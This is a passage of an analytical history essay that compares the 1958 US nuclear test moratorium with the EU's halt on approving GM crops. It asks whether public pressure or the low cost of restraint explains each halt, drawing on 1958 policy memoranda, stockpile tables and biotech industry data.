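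A reader objected to how the researcher had originally calculated the effect of protest, which was as 100 per cent minus the chance that the halt would have happened without it. If that chance was 60 per cent, the formula gives an effect of 40 percentage points, which assumes that protest made the halt certain. If the chance with protest was 80 per cent, the effect was 20 points. The fact that the halt happened does not show that it was bound to happen, so the formula overstates the effect by an unknown amount.

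The researcher accepted the point and redefined the effect as the difference between the two probabilities. That is the right quantity, but nobody can observe either probability for an event that happened once. The estimate also doesn't show whether protest was necessary, because an effect of 30 points is compatible with a chance of up to 70 per cent that Europe would have stopped approvals without any protest.

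### Where pressure and cost fit together

The two explanations conflict over halts that decision-makers expect to be costly. If low cost is strictly necessary, no campaign could have stopped tests that Eisenhower considered vital, whereas a large enough one could have if pressure was decisive. The refusal to halt tests in 1954 fits both explanations, because the tests seemed more valuable then than in 1958 and the protest was weaker.

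The two explanations are compatible if public pressure explains why a halt happened at all and the cost of restraint explains where and when it happened. Dulles's memorandum supports this reading, since he weighed "slight" military gains against large political losses. He might have accepted the same political losses if the military gains had looked large, and even slight gains might have been reason enough to continue testing if nobody abroad had objected.

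Once he saw the halt coming, Eisenhower also tried to make it less of a sacrifice. *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* (Greene, 1958) records the two men discussing growing foreign pressure on 10 July. Eisenhower said they would probably have to make a political decision soon. He was therefore inclined to tell the Atomic Energy Commission to add to Hardtack any further tests that it and the Defense Department really needed.

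The lower cost of restraint may help explain why the moratorium happened in Europe, where the biotechnology industry was smaller than in the United States, though Stephan denies that European industry encouraged the strict rules. Cost explains the timing less well. The size of the industry can hardly explain why the Commission approved a contested maize in January 1997 but no new crop during the moratorium. Public opposition and the Commission's standing had changed far more than the industry's size had.

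Campaigners may also have reduced the cost of restraint by destroying much of the market for GM food. In the invented example of the two ministers, a halt is unpopular with farmers, who want to grow the crops. If supermarkets refuse the harvest, farmers gain much less from permission to plant, and a minister who withholds it loses fewer of their votes. Seed companies also lose less from a halt, because the boycott has already eliminated many of the sales that approval would have brought.

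The order of events partly supports this view. The major supermarkets removed GM ingredients between March 1998 and the spring of 1999, so the market for GM crops had already shrunk when ministers called for a suspension that June. But the last approval came in October 1998, while the supermarkets were still removing the ingredients, and Austria had begun banning approved crops even earlier. The boycott can help explain why governments found it easy to commit to the halt and maintain it, but it cannot fully explain why approvals stopped.

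## What stopping nuclear tests cost the nuclear powers

American officials spent much of 1958 arguing in secret about what the United States would lose by halting nuclear tests. Their papers are good evidence because most predate Eisenhower's decision and they were not written for the public. The officials largely agreed about the state of the weapons but disagreed about what should count as a loss.

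### What the last tests supplied

The Hardtack test series began in the Pacific on 28 April 1958. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Quarterly Progress Report to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1958) lists 34 nuclear tests there and one safety test to check that an accident to a weapon would not cause a nuclear explosion. The weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore sponsored 29 of the nuclear tests, and the Defense Department sponsored the other five to study the effects of nuclear explosions under water and at high altitude.

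The results soon affected production. The Commission chose one device from the series as the basis for a new thermonuclear bomb, which would have an ordinary version and a "clean" version that would spread less fallout. It cancelled a missile warhead after a test because another design in the same weight class could produce a slightly bigger explosion.

A second round of tests followed in Nevada, and the coming halt made it larger. In *Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (McCone)* (1958), John McCone, who had replaced Strauss as chairman, told Eisenhower that the Commission and the Defense Department had looked for essential tests that they could fit in by 31 October. They planned nine explosions, six of which the Commission had already intended to hold that autumn. Eisenhower approved the plan on 29 August, a week after his public offer. The approved number later grew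 to fifteen, with one more in reserve and ten to twelve safety tests.

Eisenhower had favoured such additions since July. The Defense Department had also asked for a high-yield test of a new missile warhead in the Pacific, but McCone dropped it after talking to the president.

### Production during the halt

The United States kept building warheads throughout the moratorium. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the official count. *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table circulated by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP, gives estimates for the other powers.

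| Warheads | 1958 | 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, official count | 7,345 | 22,229 |
| United States, year-end estimate | 9,822 | 24,126 |
| Soviet Union, year-end estimate | 869 | 2,471 |
| Britain, year-end estimate | 22 | 50 |

The two American rows probably differ because they refer to different dates. The estimate of 9,822 is halfway between the official counts for 1958 and 1959, and the estimates for 1959 and 1960 follow the same pattern. Whoever compiled them seems to have treated the official counts as figures for 30 June, when the government's financial year then ended, and averaged consecutive counts to estimate the December totals. In both series, the American stockpile grew to between two and a half and three times its initial size.

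According to the Department of Energy data, the number of warheads built each year rose from 2,619 in 1958 to 7,088 in 1959 and 7,178 in 1960. Some were new models. In the summer of 1958 the Commission had begun making new warheads, including one for the Jupiter and Thor missiles. Production that quarter was 22 per cent below forecast, but the Commission expected to catch up by January 1959, two months into the halt in testing.

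The United States lost no warheads by halting tests, but the halt could have kept it from developing better ones, and the argument in 1958 was about that risk. Killian and his staff based their case for a halt on the range of designs the laboratories had already tested, not on the size of the stockpile. The fresh test data therefore matter more to the low-cost explanation than the large stockpile does.

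### The Bethe panel

In January 1958 the National Security Council asked for a study of whether inspectors could police a halt to nuclear tests and what each side would lose in weapons technology. The physicist Hans Bethe led a panel from the weapons laboratories, the Air Force, the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA. The State Department later published the panel's conclusions, dated 27 March, in its diplomatic records series, *Foreign Relations of the United States*, as the *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*.

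The panel expected that by the end of 1958, American warheads would produce bigger explosions than Soviet warheads of the same weight in nearly all weight classes. The United States would have tested designs weighing from 100 to 20,000 pounds. Its heavy warheads would be close to the practical limit of performance, and its medium ones would be reasonably well advanced. All of this depended on the Hardtack test series, and the panel called a halt to testing before the series ended undesirable and practically not feasible.

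Several weapons would still need tests after that. The panel named light thermonuclear warheads for the Polaris submarine missile, for defence against enemy missiles, and for a second generation of long-range missiles. It also named clean low-yield weapons and inexpensive small battlefield weapons. In many cases the laboratories could build a warhead without further tests, but it would be worse or more expensive. For example, they could already make very small weapons by using more of the scarce uranium or plutonium in each.

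A halt would leave the Soviet Union behind the United States, but the panel thought Soviet warheads would probably satisfy most of the country's major military needs. Soviet missiles could carry heavier loads, so the Soviet Union had less need for light warheads. The United States also wanted small nuclear weapons to offset the Soviet bloc's larger armies. A halt might therefore preserve the American lead but leave the United States short of weapons it needed more than the Soviet Union did.

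The panel did not have time to work out how these gaps would affect military strength. Its members could not agree on whether a halt to testing would be a net military advantage or disadvantage. State Department historians later described the panel as supporting a suspension, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Summary of Print Volume III*, but the panel's conclusions do not recommend one.

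Another risk was that the Soviet Union would test in secret. The panel wanted about 70 observation stations in the Soviet Union and China, backed by mobile inspectors and some overflight rights. None of the stations existed when the moratorium began, and they would have taken about two years to become fully operational.

### The scientists and the Pentagon

The President's Science Advisory Committee, which Killian chaired, discussed the panel's report in Puerto Rico from 8 to 10 April. The committee concluded that a halt to testing would leave the United States technically ahead for at least several years, a lead it could not otherwise keep. The committee therefore wanted a satisfactory agreement as soon as possible after Hardtack.

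Killian defended this finding at Dulles's 26 April meeting with his outside advisers. The committee doubted the need for five more years of tests just to make marginal improvements and make the weapons cleaner. Killian pointed out that the United States would have warheads for Polaris and for Nike-Zeus, a planned anti-missile missile. The committee also feared that the Soviet Union, which was ahead in missiles, would soon call for a ban on missile tests. An early American move on nuclear tests might make it harder for the Soviet government to link a missile test ban to a nuclear test ban.

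The Pentagon started from much the same estimates and reached the opposite conclusion. Quarles, in *Memorandum From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Quarles)*, accepted that the United States led in warhead design, and that the Soviet Union would catch up more slowly without tests than with them. But he did not think that a lead in warheads was an adequate measure of military strength. The Soviet Union could compensate for inferior warheads with bigger rockets, better accuracy or greater numbers. He warned that a halt that September would abort or drastically limit five programmes:

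- research on explosions at very high altitudes, which designers of missile defences needed
- a second generation of land-based and submarine missiles that would cost less and react faster
- economical warheads for battlefield units and air defence
- clean weapons of low and medium yield
- weapons with complete protection against accidental nuclear explosions

Quarles agreed with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, that a halt to testing would work to the "distinct disadvantage" of the United States in the long run. He was willing to accept that disadvantage as part of a wider agreement that also reduced stockpiles, limited armed forces and guarded against surprise attack.

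The chiefs repeated their objection on 30 April, when pressure for a halt had grown. Writing on their behalf in *Memorandum From Twining to McElroy*, Twining said the country needed a complete range of weapons to meet any threat with the right amount of force. He argued that even a wholly successful Hardtack would not supply that range, and that a halt in the foreseeable future would stop research far short of the goal. The chiefs also rejected the idea that numerical superiority alone would be enough to deal with every future situation.

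The scientists judged a halt by how it would change the American lead over the Soviet Union, and by that measure a halt after Hardtack could even be a gain. The chiefs looked at how many of the weapons they wanted would remain unfinished, so every halt looked like a loss to them. Their standard was a poor guide to when testing should stop, because a military service can always think of another weapon it needs. The scientists' standard also had a weakness, since the Bethe panel had found that the two countries did not need the same warheads.

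In January, Strauss had told the National Security Council that the United States could still stock warheads for its long-range and intermediate-range missiles if tests stopped for two years from that September. He said the laboratories would lose momentum but would not suffer a serious setback if tests then resumed. He worried mainly about the effect on small clean weapons and peaceful uses of hydrogen explosions. Although Strauss was a leading opponent of a halt, his account suggests that a short one threatened future improvements much more than the existing deterrent.

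### The cheaper concession that Dulles rejected

Early in August the State Department had to choose between a full halt to testing and a less restrictive limit. Libby and Teller had suggested limiting fallout, either by capping the amount each side could release in a year or by banning fallout outside the test sites and allowing everyone to test underground. Either version would have let the laboratories continue testing. Strauss had floated a similar idea in May, according to the Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation with Admiral Strauss* (1958). He said the government might announce that future tests would produce no fallout, if Dulles thought it politically important.

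Philip Farley, who advised Dulles on disarmament, wrote a paper against the limit, and Herter sent Killian a copy (*Letter From Acting Secretary of State Herter to the President’s Special Assistant*). Farley argued that the limit would look like a retreat from earlier Western proposals, and that the Soviet Union would refuse it, continue to exploit the issue and escape inspection. He also argued that the limit would be hard to enforce and would not keep other countries from developing nuclear weapons. He added that it would not freeze Soviet and American weapons while the United States still had "some important advantages", which he attributed to the studies by the science advisers.

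He argued that a full halt would turn each of these points in America's favour. "Most important", it would help counter the widespread image abroad of the United States as militaristic.

Farley used both explanations of the moratorium, but the frozen lead was one of six objections, while he called the country's image the most important consideration. We should not rely too heavily on his phrasing, because he was trying to persuade several agencies and had reason to include an argument for each. His choice is better evidence. If the State Department had wanted only to make the smallest concession, it would have taken the fallout limit. It preferred to give up more because the limit would not have satisfied critics abroad.

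Killian described the same choice in his reply. He wrote that the government should follow the State Department's plan if it wanted to ease international tension or freeze Soviet capabilities, but might prefer the Commission's if it wanted to keep developing weapons while partly answering public concern about fallout.

At a meeting that month, Quarles still told Dulles that "we do lose militarily" from a halt, according to the State Department record. But he accepted Dulles's judgement that the expert talks in Geneva had in effect committed the United States to suspend tests if the two sides could agree on inspection. Dulles said that he recognised the importance of tests and would have liked them to continue. He acknowledged that stopping them exposed the country to certain dangers, but he thought that as long as it could retaliate, isolation was a greater threat than a massive atomic attack.

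The choice is consistent with officials weighing the cost of restraint against the cost of continuing, but not with the simpler idea that they give the public whatever costs them least.

### Why the halt came late and covered every test

The timing seems to support the low-cost view, which predicts that campaigns win after a technology's main gains are secure. Eisenhower made his offer within a week of the last Pacific test and set the start late enough for another round of tests in Nevada. *Memorandum From Keeny to Goodpaster* passed on a White House paper that August which favoured a halt and stated that Hardtack had met essentially all important military requirements. The remaining problems in missile defence lay mainly in electronics, and better guidance would do more for ballistic missiles than bigger explosions.

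But the same paper also concluded that an earlier halt would have left the United States with a much greater relative advantage, because the Soviet Union was improving its weapons faster. It predicted that the Soviet Union would keep catching up if tests continued.

In October 1957 the physicist Isidor Rabi told Eisenhower that the president's science advisers believed the warhead for the new Soviet long-range missile had a defect. They urged the president to consider stopping tests at once, before the Soviet Union could correct it, according to the *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) in *Foreign Relations of the United States*. If preserving the American lead had been the only military concern, October 1957 would have been a better time to stop than the following autumn, when the United States did stop.

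The late date therefore fits the prediction only if we measure cost by the tests the United States would have had to give up. That cost fell sharply once the laboratories had completed Hardtack. If we measure cost by the American lead over the Soviet Union, the cost had probably been rising for years as the lead shrank. Political pressure had also risen since 1957, so cost was not the only thing that changed before the decision.

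The low-cost view also predicts that a halt will exempt whatever countries would lose most by stopping. The moratorium did exempt bomb production, although American policy was to seek an end to the production of bomb material. Under Farley's plan, tests would have resumed after three years if the Soviet Union had not agreed to end that production. McCone observed that the Soviet government would not discuss limits in areas where it was behind and hoped to catch up. The exemption thus protected the Soviet Union and Britain, which both depended on further production, rather than the United States.

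The moratorium covered every kind of nuclear test. Quarles wanted to continue explosions too small for inspectors to detect reliably, because he assumed the Soviet Union would do the same. Killian saw some value in this, since it would give the laboratories useful work. Dulles did not commit himself, and the offer Eisenhower made contained no such exception. The moratorium also covered underground tests, which should have been the easiest to exempt because they mattered to the laboratories and spread little fallout. The test ban treaty of 1963 did exempt them.

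American officials limited the burden of the halt by shortening it. Farley had proposed three years, but Quarles asked for two, and Dulles agreed that two would be much better for keeping scientists in the laboratories. McCone wondered whether the halt could be shorter still, and Eisenhower offered to stop testing one year at a time.

### Britain, the Soviet Union and France

Britain stood to lose more from the halt than the United States, because British scientists had more left to learn from tests. After the two countries began to exchange secrets in August 1958, American experts judged that British two-stage thermonuclear devices matched American knowledge of about 1954–55. British fission work was more advanced, and parts of it interested the Americans.

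In the spring of 1958 Britain insisted on finishing its planned tests and said it could not give up later ones unless the United States shared its test results, which American law did not allow. Congress amended the law on 2 July, and the next day Eisenhower sent Congress an agreement on nuclear cooperation with Britain. Congress had thirty days to veto the agreement but did not. Dulles then reported that Britain was inclined to accept a change of policy on tests because of the new law.

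According to the Atomic Energy Commission report, American officials gave Britain details in late August of the size, weight, yield and design of weapons that were in production or soon would be. In mid-September they added blueprints and material specifications. Britain still held tests that month at Christmas Island in the Pacific, where American observers watched a large explosion. Britain stopped testing when the Geneva talks began.

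Britain provides the clearest support for the low-cost view among the nuclear powers. Polls showed strong British support for a test agreement, but the government refused to stop testing until the United States had compensated it for part of what it would lose. That loss may have been smaller than Britain's demands suggest, because Britain valued American weapons information for its own sake and had every reason to ask for as much as possible.

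The Soviet Union fits the prediction less well. The American scientists thought it had more to lose from a halt than the United States did, because a halt would keep it behind. The Bethe panel believed that without further tests in 1958, the Soviet Union would lack warheads in the lower weight classes. Yet the Soviet government announced a halt first, at the end of March.

The Soviet Union probably gave up little by making this announcement, though a lasting halt might have been a greater sacrifice. It had just finished an intensive series of tests, and it could expect the United States to go ahead with the Hardtack series, which was already well into preparation. The Soviet Union would then get credit for stopping and an excuse to start again. It did resume testing that autumn, and continued until after the United States and Britain had stopped.

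The real halt, which lasted almost three years, is harder to explain. The Bethe panel thought that Soviet warheads would probably meet most major military needs by the end of 1958. If that was enough for the Soviet government, it gave up little by not testing. If it cared more about the American lead that the Science Advisory Committee hoped to preserve, it accepted a substantial loss, perhaps for the sake of its reputation or because it expected the talks to bind the United States as well.

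France had not yet tested a bomb in 1958, so a halt would have kept it from getting a proven weapon. It therefore had more at stake than countries that already had one. In August of that year, Dulles told colleagues he was less certain of French support than of British. France stayed outside the moratorium and exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960.

Farley had counted a full halt's effect on would-be nuclear powers as an advantage for the United States. That same effect meant France had much to lose by accepting a halt. The French refusal supports the low-cost view, although the comparison would be stronger if French leaders had faced as much pressure to stop as Macmillan did.

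### Complaints about cost after 1958

The halt began to look like a greater sacrifice almost as soon as it started, partly because the last American tests showed that Soviet cheating would be harder to catch. Officials had added these tests to reduce what the United States would give up by stopping, but the underground explosions in Nevada produced signals that were harder to detect than the Geneva experts had assumed. According to the later summary in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, monitors could reach the expected level of confidence only for explosions of at least 20 kilotons, instead of five. *Memorandum From Killian to Eisenhower* reported early in 1959 that a country trying to hide an underground test could weaken the signal by a factor of ten or more.

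Teller, who opposed the halt, told Strauss in December 1958 that he expected the Geneva talks to end in an agreement "to the very serious disadvantage of the United States" (Strauss 1958, *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss*). A year later, Time's *High Price of Suspension* said the laboratories and the Pentagon had no doubt that tests should resume as soon as possible. It said the moratorium was now damaging the nuclear deterrent, and mentioned the second generation of solid-fuel missiles.

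These complaints are weak evidence that the cost had risen, because they came from institutions that had opposed the halt from the beginning, and the missiles they mentioned were already on the Pentagon's list in March 1958. The difficulty of detection was a real change, and the state of the laboratories may have been another. The Bethe panel had predicted that weapons groups would deteriorate rapidly if their staff thought the halt was permanent. If they expected tests to resume, they could build up a stock of new designs. Eisenhower gave them reason to expect that by renewing the halt for short periods, and he had ordered every effort to keep the laboratories vigorous.

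The United States continued its halt on nuclear tests even after the disadvantages of stopping had apparently grown. If halts end when their disadvantages grow, it should have been the first country to resume. Eisenhower let the formal pledge lapse at the end of 1959, but he ordered no tests in his remaining year in office, perhaps because resuming still had serious disadvantages. Public opinion may have been one of them. In 1959 he believed that anger around the world would eventually force the United States to stop atmospheric tests anyway, so he preferred an agreement that would also bind the Soviet Union.

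The Soviet Union broke the moratorium instead. Its motives are much less well documented, but its military position gave it reasons to want tests. The United States had no intercontinental or submarine-launched missiles in 1958. By the end of 1961 it had 60 intercontinental missiles and 84 submarine-launched ones, according to Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. The estimated gap between the two stockpiles had grown from about 9,000 warheads to nearly 22,000. Without tests, the Soviet Union could and did build more warheads, but it could not safely replace heavy designs with much lighter ones.

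In December 1957 the CIA and other American intelligence agencies estimated that if the Soviet Union had an overriding need for tests and ran a high risk of detection, it would probably denounce a moratorium openly and blame the West. The Soviet Union did abandon the testing halt openly in 1961, but that does not prove that military need was the motive.

The Berlin crisis may also explain why the Soviet Union resumed testing. New tests could frighten the Western powers during a confrontation, and damage to the Soviet Union's reputation might have seemed less important when relations were already so bad. This would help explain the timing, because nothing suggests that Soviet warheads suddenly fell further behind in the summer of 1961. However, the Soviet Union tested the day after its August announcement, so it must have prepared while its pledge was still in force. American laboratories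 spent up to two years preparing a Pacific series. If Soviet preparations also took a long time, the plan to resume predated the worst weeks of the crisis. The Soviet military may have wanted to test again because of what it lost by not testing, and Berlin may explain why Khrushchev agreed when he did, but this is a guess without Soviet records comparable to the American ones.

### Whether the halt was cheap

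When the halt began, nobody in Washington had fully worked out what the United States would lose by it. The Bethe panel had urged the Defense Department to study how each weapons system would perform without further tests, but Quarles had already doubted that the results of such a study would stay valid even for a short time. Early in 1959 Killian was still asking how much the weapons programme would lose if tests were confined to underground or outer space. The claim that the United States would lose little by a complete halt therefore rested on the scientists' judgement about the American lead.

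Eisenhower used a similar standard. In 1960 he told his advisers that he would do nothing that worked to the relative disadvantage of the United States against the Soviet Union, according to *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* in Foreign Relations of the United States. The chiefs, by contrast, wanted a complete range of weapons whatever the Soviet Union had. Eisenhower made the decision, and by his standard the American halt in 1958 therefore required little sacrifice. The Pentagon saw a greater sacrifice, and Quarles and Dulles both accepted the halt while expecting some military loss.

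Deliberate choices were also a large part of why the nuclear powers lost little by stopping. Officials delayed the start, added tests, kept the moratorium short, maintained the laboratories and compensated Britain. They did most of this because they expected to have to stop. A permanent ban in the spring of 1958, which many campaigners wanted, would have made them give up considerably more.

The advice Eisenhower received also changed. In 1954 his advisers were united against a moratorium. Four years later, Strauss and the Pentagon still opposed one, but a committee of eminent scientists told him that a halt would preserve the American lead. He could believe either side, and public pressure had by then given him a reason to prefer the scientists. That pressure may therefore have affected how much he thought the United States would lose by halting tests, as well as how much loss he was willing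 to accept.

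## What refusing new GM crops cost European governments

Europe stopped approving GM crops when its farmers had hardly begun to plant them, whereas the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons after its laboratories had collected most of the data they wanted. Wesseler (2014), in *Biotechnologies and agrifood strategies*, records about 24,000 hectares of insect-resistant maize in the EU in 1998, 22,000 of them in Spain. Farmers worldwide planted 27.8 million hectares of GM crops that year, excluding China (Franks, 1999). The EU had less than a thousandth of the total, so few European farmers could complain that a halt had taken away something they relied on.

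A government that refused new GM crops might still lose seed companies, research jobs and future exports. Those losses are harder to judge from the size of the harvest.

### The size of the industry

The political scientists Diahanna Lynch and David Vogel compared the biotechnology industries of Europe and the United States in a conference paper that Just Food reported on. The field trial figures below come from an article in Nature Biotechnology that the campaign site GMWatch reproduced.

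| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology companies, 1996–97 | 485 | about 1,300 |
| Employees, 1996–97 | 39,000 | 153,000 |
| Revenue, 1996–97 | $3.1 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Requests to hold GM crop trials | 254 in 1998 | 900 to 1,100 a year around 2002 |

Europe's biotechnology industry employed 39,000 people, a quarter of the American workforce, and earned a sixth of the American revenue. Only some of those jobs can have depended on seeds, because the figures cover all biotechnology and the economist Moschini notes that medicine attracts the largest share of the industry's research spending.

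Europe looks stronger when measured by field trials. In 1998 European researchers applied to run about a quarter as many trials as Americans did a few years later, although almost nobody in Europe was selling GM seed yet. According to Times Higher Education's *Putting GM trials back on the table*, multinationals and other well-funded teams ran about 65 per cent of the European trials, and small and medium-sized companies ran only 6 per cent. Public institutes and universities ran the rest.

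European inventors also produced relatively little in the agricultural life sciences, according to Graff and colleagues. So hardly any domestic companies had a strong reason to campaign for patents on genetically engineered plants when European governments considered whether to allow them.

Forecasts of GM crop sales were guesswork, so a minister in 1999 could find support for almost any estimate of what Europe would miss. Franks cites a forecast that the world market would pass $2 billion by 2000. A tenth of that would have earned European firms about $200 million a year, a trivial sum for fifteen rich countries. In *Genes, Trade, and Regulation*, Bernauer (2003) thought the sector could grow into a market worth several hundred billion dollars, but he also asked whether it would disappoint its promoters as nuclear power had. Around 2000 some analysts expected GM seed sales to stay flat for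 several years, according to a report by the campaign group RAFI that GMWatch carried.

### Two European giants

Two of the three leading companies in GM seeds were nevertheless European, and the third, Monsanto, was American. Hoechst of Germany and Rhône-Poulenc of France merged to form Aventis in 1999. Novartis of Switzerland and the Anglo-Swedish company AstraZeneca combined their farm businesses as Syngenta in 2000.

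These companies could make money from GM seeds without selling them in Europe. Aventis inherited Liberty Link, an oilseed rape that tolerates the company's weedkiller. Franks reports that farmers planted 16,000 hectares of it in 1995 and 150,000 in 1996, and that about 500,000 were planned for 1997. Canada was the main market, so a European halt did not affect most of this business. Syngenta had its headquarters in Switzerland, which is outside the EU and had no vote on approvals.

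A European government could therefore lose little from a halt even when a world-leading company was based in its country. Zilberman and colleagues suggest that the US federal government, by contrast, had an interest in promoting GM crops because exporting them improved the balance of trade.

Companies could move their research out of Europe, and many did. Requests for field trials fell from 254 in 1998 to 61 in 2001 and an estimated 33 in 2002. Two-thirds of large companies cancelled at least one project. According to Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology*, a study for the European Commission found that large firms had moved research, trials and commercial launches outside the EU, while small and medium-sized firms had stopped innovative work on GM plants.

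The moratorium was only partly responsible for the cancelled projects. The companies and institutes surveyed said they cancelled them mainly because of the unclear legal situation, low public acceptance and an uncertain market. About 22 per cent gave legal uncertainty as the main reason, according to CORDIS. Some of the research would probably have left Europe even if governments had kept approving GM crops, because supermarkets were refusing to sell them.

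By 2003 the Commission was calling for "urgent action" to reverse the fall in biotechnology investment, as Manufacturing Chemist's *Fall in biotech investment worries EU* (2003) reported. The halt had cost more than the small harvest of 1998 suggested. But each laboratory that moved abroad left its former host country with less to lose by keeping the restrictions, so these departures may have made the policy easier to maintain.

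### Whether pesticide makers wanted the halt

The economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman argue that restrictions on GM crops protected Europe's large chemical pesticide industry. Maize that produces its own insecticide competes with the insecticides farmers would otherwise spray.

Sales of farm chemicals reportedly fell by about 10 per cent around 2000, as farmers spent the money on GM seeds with pest-control traits instead. Many of the chemical suppliers who lost business were European, while most GM seed producers were American. Zilberman and colleagues call this one factor in Europe's hostility to the crops. Graff and colleagues say that established suppliers benefit if the public stays doubtful about biotechnology. They cite evidence that European and American consumers had similar attitudes at first, which would have left interest groups room to influence opinion.

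If this is right, the halt won governments some support from industry, and the low-cost view explains the European case even better than its defenders usually think.

Stephan replies that there is little evidence that European industry or the main farming organisations did much to encourage strict rules. Large European companies such as Syngenta and Bayer competed with American ones around the world and followed similar strategies. He draws on the political scientists Kristin Rosendal and Robert Falkner to argue that losing sales and research sites in Europe benefited none of the region's agricultural biotechnology companies, large or small. He concedes that the big companies and the farmers did not think their short-term survival depended on GM crops.

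Stephan's argument is stronger. A fall in chemical sales gives pesticide makers a motive to lobby for a halt, but it does not show that they did. The motive was also mixed, because a crop that tolerates a particular weedkiller helps to sell that weedkiller. Liberty Link crops could increase Aventis's chemical sales while an insect-resistant maize reduced them. Companies that moved their GM research abroad evidently still wanted the technology.

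His concession supports a weaker version of the claim. A company with a profitable chemical business could wait for European policy to change, whereas one that depended entirely on GM seeds would have had to fight. Ministers would then have met less resistance than the size of Syngenta and Aventis suggests, even if neither company wanted the restrictions.

### What farmers and shoppers gave up

In *Plant Biotechnology potential impact for improving pest management in European agriculture*, the National Center for Food and Agricultural Policy, an American research organisation, estimated what European growers could have gained from GM crops. For each pest problem, its researchers measured current pesticide use, crop losses and the cost of control. They then compared growers' costs to estimate how much land farmers would switch to a GM variety, and calculated the change in net income. They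 concluded that widespread adoption in eight crops or groups of crops, including maize, wheat, potatoes and sugar beet, would bring growers significant yield increases and savings.

This method shows what farmers could gain in the field. It is less reliable as a forecast of income, because farmers also have to sell the harvest, and in 1999 the large supermarket chains were refusing GM ingredients. Separating GM and non-GM crops would also have reduced the gain. The Commission estimated in 2000 that keeping them apart from farm to consumer could raise raw material costs by up to 17 per cent (Clarke, 2000, *Isolating GM crops will see costs soar*). The organic farming movement used this cost to argue for bans. IFOAM EU's *Socio-economic Impacts of GMOs on European Agriculture*, based partly on interviews with food companies, argues that a ban on growing GM crops keeps the cost of separation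 manageable.

Bernauer found that, even where farmers could sell GM crops freely, the record from 1996 to 2002 did not show substantial gains for the average grower, although some had benefited. He thought convenience and biotechnology firms' marketing explained much of the crops' spread.

Shoppers also had little to gain, according to the estimates available in 1999. Bernauer cites a calculation from that year that full worldwide adoption of GM maize and soya would make maize 4.9 per cent cheaper and soya 1.7 per cent cheaper than if no one adopted them. Zilberman and colleagues later put the reduction at 10 per cent for maize and 20 to 40 per cent for soya. European governments may therefore have given up more than they expected, but only the smaller figures could have influenced their decision.

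Europeans received part of the benefit of GM crops without growing them. When American and Argentine farmers produced more soya, the world price fell, and European livestock farmers who imported it paid less. A halt on all GM imports would have deprived them of that saving. Nielsen and Anderson (2000), in *Global Market Effects of Alternative European Responses to GMOs*, modelled how Europe's choice of policy would affect world markets. Graff and colleagues cite this study as evidence that excluding the technology harms European consumers through prices, though they accept that wealthy consumers can afford to be cautious.

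These losses were small and spread over many people, which is consistent with the low-cost view. The timing fits less well, because under that view campaigns should win late, and the European campaign won almost at the start. The world's GM area grew from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to about 43 million in 2000, and Europe stopped approving new GM crops in the middle of that growth. Governments gave up most of the benefits that promoters were forecasting.

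The halt was politically easy because the people who would have received those benefits did not yet have them. A farmer who has never planted a crop is less likely to protest than one who has to stop planting it. The cost of restraint can therefore be low early in a technology's life, before many voters depend on it, and late, when the next step adds little. The prediction needs to be revised to allow for this, which also makes it easier to satisfy.

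### Feed, medicine and Spanish maize

The low-cost view also predicts that a halt will spare the uses that would be most expensive to stop. Animal feed is the best European example. The EU depends on imported vegetable protein, especially soya, to feed its livestock, as Smart, Blum and Wesseler (2015) note in *EU Member States’ Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops*. Soya that already had approval kept arriving during the moratorium. Approvals later resumed, and by 2015 the EU allowed 61 GM crops for import and processing but only one for cultivation, while the United States had approved 115 for cultivation.

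The labelling rules of 2003 made the same distinction. Oil pressed from GM soya must carry a label, but meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM soya need not, because soya was much harder to replace in feed than in foods such as biscuits. Lack of public concern does not fully explain the exemption. In 1999 the British supermarkets Safeway and Sainsbury's had promised to stop selling products from animals raised on GM feed, so at least some customers objected to them.

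Feed became a problem again when exporting countries began to grow GM varieties that the EU had not approved. A trace of one could make a whole shipload illegal. LEI (2008), a Dutch agricultural research institute, warned that this could reduce the supply of raw materials and harm European farming and food companies. In 2011 the EU agreed to tolerate up to 0.1 per cent of certain unapproved GM material in feed, but kept the limit at zero for food. Governments relaxed restraint only for the use where it had grown more expensive, which is close to what the low-cost view predicts.

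Medicine is a weaker example. Doctors have prescribed human insulin from GM bacteria since 1982, and Zilberman and colleagues estimate that 40 to 45 per cent of new drugs involve some genetic modification. A halt would have seriously harmed patients and drug companies. But people also had less reason to object to bacteria in a sealed tank than to maize in an open field, and the benefit of insulin is obvious to diabetics. The harm from a halt and the weak opposition would both have protected GM medicine, so its survival doesn't show which mattered more.

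The use of GM yeast in cheesemaking suggests that public opposition mattered. Since the 1980s, manufacturers have used the yeast to make chymosin, an enzyme that curdles milk and traditionally came from calves' stomachs. According to Wesseler, French cheesemakers adopted the yeast-made enzyme in 1998, the same year that France refused a GM oilseed rape. Cheesemakers would have found it inconvenient to give up the new enzyme, but they had long managed without it. Governments still exempted it from labelling, probably because few people knew or cared about it.

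Spanish farmers kept planting insect-resistant maize throughout the moratorium, on between 20,000 and 58,000 hectares a year. The Spanish government signed one of the June 1999 declarations, but that did not require farmers to uproot any crops. The maize was valuable to Spanish farmers, and their government never banned it. By 2012 Spain had 116,306 hectares of it, 87 per cent of the EU's total.

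France is an exception to the same prediction. Its farmers increased their GM maize from 5,000 hectares in 2006 to 21,147 in 2007, and the government then banned it. By that measure the cost of restraint had risen fourfold, but it was still small for a country of France's size. Smart and colleagues mention a trade-off between GM crops and nuclear energy in French bargaining with environmentalists. If the government gave way on maize to protect nuclear power, which produces most of the country's electricity, it made the smaller concession, much as Dulles had when he compared a test halt with other gestures.

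### How governments with more at stake voted

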